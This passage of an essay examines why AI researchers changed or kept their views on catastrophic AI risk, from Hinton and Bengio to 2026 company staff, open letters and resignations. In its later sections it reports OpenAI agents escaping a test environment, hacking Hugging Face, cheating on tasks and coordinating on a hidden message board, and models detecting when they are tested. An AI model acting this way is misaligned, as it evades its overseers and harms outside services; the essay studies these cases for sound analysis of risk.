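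LeCun's claim that such a machine would be safe rests on a different argument. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people want to dominate because evolution rewarded social animals that did, and that a machine without that history would not want to dominate just because it was intelligent. LeCun expects engineers to write obedience and safety limits into its objectives. Safety researchers answer that instrumental incentives don't depend on evolved instincts, and they doubt that anyone knows how to write those limits correctly. Gates heard the same dispute in 2022.

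In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches AI at Stanford, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he argued in more detail that people already steer things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states, well enough without controlling them completely. He said engineers can't control an aircraft perfectly either, because of wind, but they made flying safe by learning from early failures. Ng thinks AI will improve gradually enough for the same process to work. He has also accused large companies of playing up the risk of extinction to win regulations that would burden smaller competitors and freely available models.

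In December 2023 he described trying to make GPT-4 kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause them. The model refused to use the function. This was a fair reply to claims that existing chatbots would pursue a goal regardless of the harm, but it shows little about far more capable systems. The aircraft comparison is stronger, and fails only if an early accident could be too large to learn from or if a machine could hide its faults from the people testing it.

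### Doubts about explosive growth

Some academic researchers accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that it will suddenly escape human control. Field, Douglas and Krueger found this doubt more common in universities than in the leading companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between developing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting hospitals, banks and factories to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and because regulators and insurers demand evidence of safety. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to rebuild them around the new motors.

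Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A program that answers hard questions has no power over a bank until someone connects it to one, and each connection gives people a chance to impose limits. The fast progress that surprised the forecasters doesn't refute this, because they were predicting test scores, and adoption could still be slow while scores rise quickly. The argument has less force inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish training it, without waiting for an outside institution such as a hospital to approve it.

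### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Most of these sceptics rejected the case for catastrophe from the start. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked among the people who had developed that case. He re-examined the classic arguments, especially those in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and explained in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast why he found them weaker than their influence suggested.

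Garfinkel's first objection was that the classic stories usually have one system quickly get far ahead of everything else. If progress is more gradual, people will see weaker versions of the same fault first, and many other AI systems will be available to help contain a bad one.

He also questioned the step from "most possible goals would be dangerous" to "the goals we build will probably be dangerous", because engineers don't pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of metal would not fly, but we can infer little from that about whether the next aircraft will.

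His third point was that engineers have to develop a system's abilities and its goals together. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust, and the robot knocks over vases to get at the dust. The robot won't be useful enough to sell until the company improves its goal. In the classic arguments, by contrast, somebody usually builds a brilliant mind first and then gives it a badly worded instruction.

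Garfinkel still thought the risks deserved more work than they were getting, and he did not conclude that AI was safe. A weak argument for a danger is not evidence against that danger. The cleaning robot is also a limited example, because its owner can see the broken vase. If a system behaved well during testing because it could tell it was being tested, its engineers would see nothing to fix.

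## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent most of their careers developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2023 both decided that their field might be heading for disaster. Theirs are the best-documented changes of mind among AI builders. A reporter recorded Hinton's views on the danger in 2015, and Bengio published a long essay about his change of mind within months, so we can compare their current accounts with their earlier statements.

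### What Hinton thought in 2015

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom at a conference. Hinton did not expect AI "sooner than 2070". He put himself "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to the extract on the blog New Savanna (2015).

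Khatchadourian also asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because she is biologically primed to respond, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton made the same argument to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. He already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine eight years before he became publicly alarmed. In 2023 he changed his mind about when such a machine would arrive. That May he told the *New York Times* that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did.

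### The argument about identical copies

Hinton told *Wired* in May 2023 that he was surprised when a Google language model explained why a joke he had made up was funny. Another surprise came from his own research into making computers learn more like brains. In December 2022 he published a paper that discussed analogue hardware, in which each machine stores what it learns in the physical quirks of its own circuits. Such a machine would use little power, but its knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain, and this work made him look hard at what digital computers can do that brains can't.

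Hinton explained the difference in a *New Yorker* interview broadcast in late 2023 (WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*). A company can run 10,000 copies of one network, with each copy reading different text. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change to improve its predictions. The computers combine those changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each has learned from everything the others read.

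This works because a given connection does the same job in every copy. People's brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's. People have to use words instead, and speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that speed, sending a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

Hinton also noticed that the largest language models contained far more knowledge than any one person, though they had at most about a trillion connections and a human brain has 100 trillion. He suspected that their learning method was better than the brain's.

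The argument about copies is a good reason to think that digital systems can come to know more than any person. But the new evidence for Hinton was how well systems trained on many machines worked. He already knew the method, because engineers had been training networks on machines that pooled their updates for at least a decade.

An AI that knows more than people is not necessarily dangerous to them. Hinton used the idea of instrumental incentives to explain why it could be. Safety researchers had been making this argument for years, and he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks".

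### Leaving Google

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google after a decade there. He said he had resigned so that he could speak about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2023), and he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

Hinton's resignation shows that he wanted to speak freely, but he gave up less by leaving than most builders would have. He was 75, he had sold a company to Google for $44 million, and he told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He also said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly.

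Reporters disagreed about whether Hinton regretted his research. Fortune (2023) repeated the *New York Times*' account that he did, along with his remark that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him for *The New Yorker*, said he didn't. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that he worried about where it would lead.

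### Bengio and Russell's book

Bengio set out his reasons in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI systems that have the wrong goals. He understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was, on balance, good for science and society, and he carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way".

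Bengio had ignored catastrophic risk because he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries off, that society would enjoy large benefits first, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems so unlike the existing ones. He did worry about nearer harms. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

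When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its mistakes reassured him. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, the ability he thought neural networks most lacked. As far as he could tell, its developers had changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and data.

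Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply this missing ability. He reasoned that if existing methods were already closing the gap, and his own might soon close the rest, human-level AI could not be centuries away. He now estimated that it would take 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

After ChatGPT, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also expected human-level machines much sooner, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. Bengio's case suggests why some builders reacted differently. He had believed such machines were far off and used that as an excuse for not examining the danger. When ChatGPT changed that belief, he had to think again about Russell's argument, which he had understood four years earlier and set aside. He read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

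He also wrote that he often thought about his grandchild, then 20 months old. He said he could neither rationally reject the possibility of catastrophe nor ignore what he felt for the boy.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. People look for some reason to accept or reject a claim, depending on which they want to do.

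Bengio thinks the wish to see himself as good and his work as useful kept him from taking the risk seriously. Most people have that wish, he wrote, and it hurts to think that one has contributed to something destructive. He had built his career and identity on the idea that his science helped people. His colleagues mostly dismissed the danger with the same arguments, which made those arguments easy to accept, and changing sides meant admitting a mistake in front of them. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he says he sees the same thing in AI companies, whose staff believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. "It's not money," he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026, adding that people want to feel good about their work.

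Experiments on professionals support part of this. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five cases. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the audited company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. Nobody's income depended on the answer, so an imagined loyalty was enough to bias the auditors' professional judgment.

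Expertise protects against some biases. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public, varying the politically charged details but not the law. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' didn't, even though the judges were as divided as the public over climate change and marijuana.

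AI builders who forecast a catastrophe are worse placed than either group. Like the auditors, they have a stake in the answer, and a real one, but they lack the judges' agreed method for reaching it. A degree in computer science doesn't teach anyone how to estimate the chance of losing control of a machine that nobody has built. Neither experiment involved AI researchers, though, so the results make Bengio's explanation plausible but don't show that it is right.

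Having a motive for a belief also doesn't make the belief false. Wiblin objected that sceptics explain away the worried side's views too, by saying that worried people have been deluded by too much science fiction or want to think their safety work matters. He finds this unpersuasive and doubts that sceptics like it any better when their own views are explained this way. Bengio agreed that people have to answer the sceptics' arguments one at a time. He said that for a while he had hoped somebody would reassure him, and that he talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but they did not convince him.

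### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, became one of the best-known writers on minds and machines with his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He spent the following decades criticising the kind of AI that Hinton and Bengio were building. He thought real intelligence needed something much subtler than statistics drawn from huge amounts of data.

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a colleague put to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time. He took the answers as proof of how hollow the system was. A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing, which he called "a very traumatic experience". He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to rival people.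 Now he thought they might soon leave humanity behind and be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He was especially surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything like thought.

Douglas Hofstadter still didn't admire what AI systems wrote, and in *The Atlantic* in July 2023 he objected to an essay that GPT-4 had produced in his voice. His fear of AI was also partly old. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He feared then that creativity would turn out to be a bag of simple tricks, but by 2023 his fear was that people would no longer matter much.

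Hofstadter had no career in deep learning to protect, so Bengio's obstacle did not apply to him. If anything, he had a motive to keep believing that the method could not work, and giving up that belief hurt his pride somewhat. He described his shock and his changed expectations but gave no argument about how AI would do harm. His testimony is useful evidence that the systems of 2023 had surprised an expert critic, but much weaker evidence that they are dangerous. Mitchell, who knew his reasons as well as anyone and saw the same systems, argued against Bengio that June on the sceptics' side of the Munk debate.

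### How far to trust the accounts

Hinton's recollections of his old forecasts don't match. In 2015 he put human-level AI at least 55 years away. In 2023 he remembered having thought it was 30 to 50 years away "or even longer", while Rothman understood him to have thought it might take 100. According to Shivaune Field, he said in Toronto that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed smarter-than-human networks would be a good thing. That is hard to reconcile with his statements in 2015, when he called himself hopeless and foresaw governments terrorising people. He may have been describing how he felt about the science rather than its uses, but his later account makes his change of mind sound sharper than it was.

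Bengio's account has also become simpler and more dramatic. In the 2023 essay, he writes that his concern "gradually grew" over a winter and a spring, after weeks of looking for ChatGPT's faults. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI company staff, he writes that the conflict became too much when ChatGPT came out, and that "at that moment" he felt he had no choice.

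His explanation has shifted towards emotion too. The essay is mostly about evidence on capability and timing. By April 2026 he was telling Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome the emotions that mislead people, and that love for his children had overcome them in his case. Both explanations may be true, because evidence can change a forecast while love for one's family motivates action on it. The essay is the better guide to what happened because it was written closer to the events and includes details that don't flatter him.

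Wiblin told Bengio that in 2019 he had called worries about loss of control "ridiculous" in the *New York Times*. Bengio replied that he had probably meant the *Terminator* films, with their time travel, but admitted that he had been "hiding behind" the belief that the danger was far off.

Hinton and Bengio also did not change their minds independently. In his essay, Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 for the argument that digital machines will automatically surpass people once they match them. Both men also reacted to the same few products within the same few months. A builder who treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence is therefore counting some of the evidence twice.

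Both could change sides with little risk to their careers. Hinton was near the end of his, and Bengio was a professor with a Turing Award. The doctoral students Hobbhahn talked to often agreed with him about AI safety but stayed in their fields because they needed publications and jobs. Junior researchers may have had the same thoughts as Hinton in 2023 without anyone hearing about it. But seniority can also make a reversal harder, because an older scientist has more past work to question.

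Perhaps the strongest reason for caution is that other pioneers, including LeCun, saw the same systems and did not change their minds. How builders interpreted the chatbots depended on what they thought AI still lacked. Bengio thought it lacked deliberate reasoning, and then saw that appear. LeCun was waiting for an understanding of the physical world, and he considered fluent text weak evidence of that.

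### What the two men have said about the odds

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS News only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By December 2024 he put the chance at 10% to 20% within 30 years. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he quoted the lower figure to account for people who thought the risk was smaller. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

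In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable guess for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work out the number. 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports that he also said he used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is ten or fewer.

Hinton's percentage has hardly changed since 2024, but the period it covers has shrunk. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while over ten years it is about 1% a year. If he means the figures literally, he now thinks each coming year is about three times as dangerous as he did in 2024.

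Hinton may not mean his figures that literally. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, said the same month that the 10% figure had no scientific basis and was one famous scientist's intuition, according to 澎湃新闻's *我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026). Hinton had more or less conceded this on television. But nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event from past cases, so a figure close to zero would also be an intuition.

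Bengio explained how he reached his number. In July 2023 he told ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that he had arrived at about a 20% chance of catastrophe. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, a somewhat higher chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and about a 50% chance that humanity would fail to hold off the attack. If the middle figure was 80%, the sum works:

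0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

Since then he has mostly stopped estimating the risk and instead talks about how much risk is tolerable. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. This lets him avoid arguments about whether the figure should be 5% or 20%, but it also makes it harder to tell whether his view of the danger has changed.

### Hinton's campaign and Bengio's laboratory

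Hinton has not gone back to research. He gives talks and interviews, speaks at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and used his Nobel speech to call for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety. He and Bengio have signed several open letters, including one against developing superintelligence, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports.

Hinton sounded more hopeful for a while in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in August he proposed giving AI systems a "maternal instinct" so that they would care about weaker humans and not want to control them. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He had used the same example in 2015, as an exception that depended on biology. Nobody has shown how to build the equivalent into a machine. In November 2026 he told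 a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

Bengio has made the problem the focus of his work. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular assessment of the evidence. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He wrote in October 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

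LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Companies train today's language models to predict what a person would write next and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks this teaches the models to please people and to pursue goals nobody chose. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts from things that somebody merely said. If it read many claims that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that some people wrongly believe this.

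Such a system would have no goals and no preference about the outcomes it predicts. A company could use it to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. Bengio believes he can later turn the predictor into an agent with the same guarantees.

Bengio has become more hopeful. In 2025 he was still "as concerned as ever", according to OODA Loop's *A ‘Godfather of AI’ Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, but in January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". He told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which a Scientist AI would be safe.

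He is no less worried about the world outside his laboratory. In September 2026 he told AFP (2026), "We're losing control". Soon afterwards he briefed the UN Security Council on recent incidents involving AI agents. In his October letter he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to controllable AI, but that he did not expect enough regulation in time. He now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built by a small group using AI is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

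These statements are compatible. Suppose Scientist AI has an 80% chance of working, and AI developers have a 25% chance of adopting it in time if it does. It would then have only a 20% chance of preventing the danger it is meant to prevent. Listeners who commented on the Wiblin interview made much the same objection. One argued that in a war or a market, a system that acts for itself would beat one that gives advice. Another thought many people would ask the honest system how to build a dangerous one.

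Bengio's theory of motivated reasoning also applies to his hope. He once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he now runs LawZero, whose purpose depends on Scientist AI succeeding. In April he had not yet published the mathematics behind his confidence. LawZero plans to train small models with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. If the new models are more honest and no less capable, other researchers will have a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on Bengio's judgement.

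## Staff of the leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Hinton spoke out after leaving Google, and Bengio did so as a professor. The people who train the newest systems work inside the leading AI companies and see each model before the public does. In 2025 most of them talked about the danger privately or anonymously. By September 2026 hundreds had signed a public statement, a few had resigned, and some had published their own odds of human extinction.

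Many of these people had been worried for years, so a public warning from one of them doesn't necessarily show a change of mind. This is especially true of AI safety staff, who often took their jobs because they were already concerned. When a builder who had concentrated on making AI systems more capable becomes alarmed, that is better evidence that working with those systems changes minds.

### Twenty-five interviews

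For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The researchers had invited 182 people, whom they found through papers, workshops and personal contacts, and they asked early participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

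Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews the reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and in 17 people feared that AI would improve faster than anyone could understand, regulate or control it. But 16 interviewees also expressed doubts about explosive growth, often because computing power, data or good ideas might run short. At least 11 must therefore have held both views. The views are compatible, because even if AI just doubled the speed of research and then levelled off, governments would have only half as long to respond to each advance.

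Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path from existing methods to automated research. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, because people often can't tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking. But one company scientist expected gradual change, and another thought that automated AI research might arrive and prove "not that big of a deal".

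### Closeness, culture and who takes the job

Some interviewees thought company researchers took explosive growth more seriously because they were closer to the newest systems. A former company scientist credited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Staff remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and the mistaken arguments that progress would stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and is sometimes "spooked" by it, while the public finds AI delightful on some days and unimpressive on others.

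Working close to the technology gives staff earlier and better information about what AI can do. They learn less from it about whether people will lose control of AI, just as ChatGPT changed researchers' forecasts of when machines would match people but not their estimates of the danger. Staff also lose this advantage when their company releases the model. If early access were the main cause of the divide, academics should come to agree with company staff some months later. The November 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development may be a sign of this, although its respondents were not the same people.

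Academics won't catch up if the companies stop releasing their best systems. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Companies would then have evidence that outsiders could not check.

Workplace culture could produce the same divide even if both groups had the same evidence. Company researchers said that their leaders raised the subject and encouraged them to discuss it. A doctoral student said that an academic who brought up an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Culture affects what people say as well as what they believe, so some academics may be more worried than they sound, and some company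 staff may be less worried. Axios adds that the Anthropic employee spends evenings and weekends with people who share the same preoccupations. It is therefore hard to tell whether company staff are influenced more by working near the newest systems or by living among people who find those systems alarming.

A third explanation is selection. Interviewees said that "deep believers" in the technology leave universities for the companies, which offer enormous salaries and research budgets. But people can believe that AI will be powerful without fearing it. Qureshi, summarising a writer's off-the-record conversations with company researchers, lists their motives for building AI despite the risks they acknowledge. These include optimism about humanity's future, a conviction that the technology is inevitable, and a wish to build a worthy successor to humanity.

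The four former company researchers had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was. They had once been as close to the newest systems as anyone, which is weak evidence that closeness isn't the whole explanation. But their knowledge was going out of date, and people with doubts may be more likely to leave. A company could tell the explanations apart by asking its researchers for their estimates on the day they start and again a year later. If newcomers are already as worried as their colleagues, most of the difference comes from who takes the job.

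The interviews can't settle this, because the sample was small and not random. Field also devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into several of them. The interviews did affect Field, who writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that he now finds the case for concern harder to dismiss than when he started.

### Pacing the Frontier

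*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, made many of these private views public. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They said society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement does not mention extinction.

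The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. More people signed later, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made the day the statement appeared, comparing the names with LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

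A signature is weak evidence of how dangerous the signatory thinks AI is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that careless pacing could do more harm than good. All three still wanted pacing to be an option. Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, complained that readers could take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, when signatories meant the end of humanity. The blogger who reproduced his criticism agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and wise because it allowed more people to sign.

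A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, made on the first day, includes 70 comments by signatories. Most of them argue for the proposal without saying what moved the writer. The others mention these reasons, and some mention more than one:

| Reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies or countries | About 20 | Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely |
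| Something seen at work | About 5 | Dawn Song of Meta reports tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software |
| Progress faster than expected | 3 | Matthew Rahtz of Google, who spent three years testing what AI can do, calls the recent pace "a shock" |
| The Hugging Face incident | 1 | Walker Smith of Meta calls it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" |

Competition was the most common reason, but it does not show that anyone had changed their estimate of the danger. The companies had been racing for years, and the race better explains why people wanted governments to act than why they thought AI was dangerous. The three who were surprised do report a change. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that AI kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving much faster than he had thought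 a year earlier, and that he was "quite scared". The pace of AI prompted both changes, as it did Bengio's in 2023.

Several of the most worried comments came from safety staff. Ethan Perez leads an alignment team at Anthropic, Micah Carroll works on misalignment at OpenAI, and Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to safety because he thought AI could go very well or very badly. They had reached their views before 2026.

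Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said models were taking over more of his team's work every month, including the design of experiments, and concluded that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whose job is to find big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), another OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, had posted in February that he could "finally feel" the existential threat from AI. Axios added that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society.

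The statement could also reveal opinions without changing them. An employee who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet if they think their colleagues disagree. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff at every company saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The opinions employees express openly can therefore shift quickly even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

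Some people outside the companies did adjust their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes scenarios about the future, raised his odds that the world would handle AI sensibly, largely because so many people had signed. Some worried participants in the 2023 forecasting debate had lowered their estimates for a similar reason.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

About a week before the statement appeared, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a controlled test environment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI staff later said that the agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*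 that the agents wanted to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing.

The incident came close to the evidence some of Gates's interviewees had asked for, which was misalignment in an existing system. Unlike the evidence that had surprised builders since ChatGPT, it concerns whether people can control AI systems as well as how capable the systems are.

How far the incident should change a builder's mind depends on what they would otherwise have expected. Someone who puts the chance that AI later escapes control at 5%, and thinks such an incident twice as likely if it does, should move to about 9.5%. Someone who agrees with Andrew Ng's comparison between AI and aircraft would expect early failures even if AI turns out to be safe, because engineers learn from them. For that person the incident is weak evidence of catastrophe, and whether the companies find and fix the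 cause matters more. The fact that nobody noticed the message board for months gives them little reassurance.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of one kind of training remained on hold. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. It also added monitoring that increases the computing needed for some training by about 20%. OpenAI said it paused partly because it had found that Astra, a model that took no part in the intrusion, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pause when a model reached that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Since the policy already required a pause, the decision does not necessarily show that OpenAI changed its mind. It released GPT-6 Astra on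 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

There is some evidence that the incident changed individual opinions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the incident had begun a broader shift in how the companies thought about building more capable systems safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought. Both accounts are second-hand, but an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that recent events showed that alignment needs more resources "than we thought".

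Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from their test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. So a builder at Anthropic could not reasonably blame the incident on carelessness at OpenAI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had done research at the two companies for three years.

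Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left when he did because the models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and the companies were under pressure to win. He called it "a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models now know when people are testing them and think about it. This weakens Garfinkel's comparison with a cleaning robot, because the robot's owner can see its faults.

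First-hand experience therefore seems to have mattered to Coxon, but he had been worried before September. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would later force it to cut corners. This fear about companies could lead him to resign without any change in his view of the technology. He said "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped Anthropic's staff justify pushing ahead. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his claim that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company. Bengio sees the same reasoning in AI companies and calls it motivated.

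Leaving cost Coxon money, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees receive their first shares after six. Most of the builders who had resigned over safety before him had already worked at their companies for years.

Others had left with similar warnings. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Alex Turner said after Coxon's post that he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about a million and Coxon's more than 100 million within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

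Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public mood, which had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Coxon's huge audience therefore shows that the public had become more willing to listen. It is no reason to believe him over Sharma, and it is almost no evidence of what builders thought.

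### Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda give their odds

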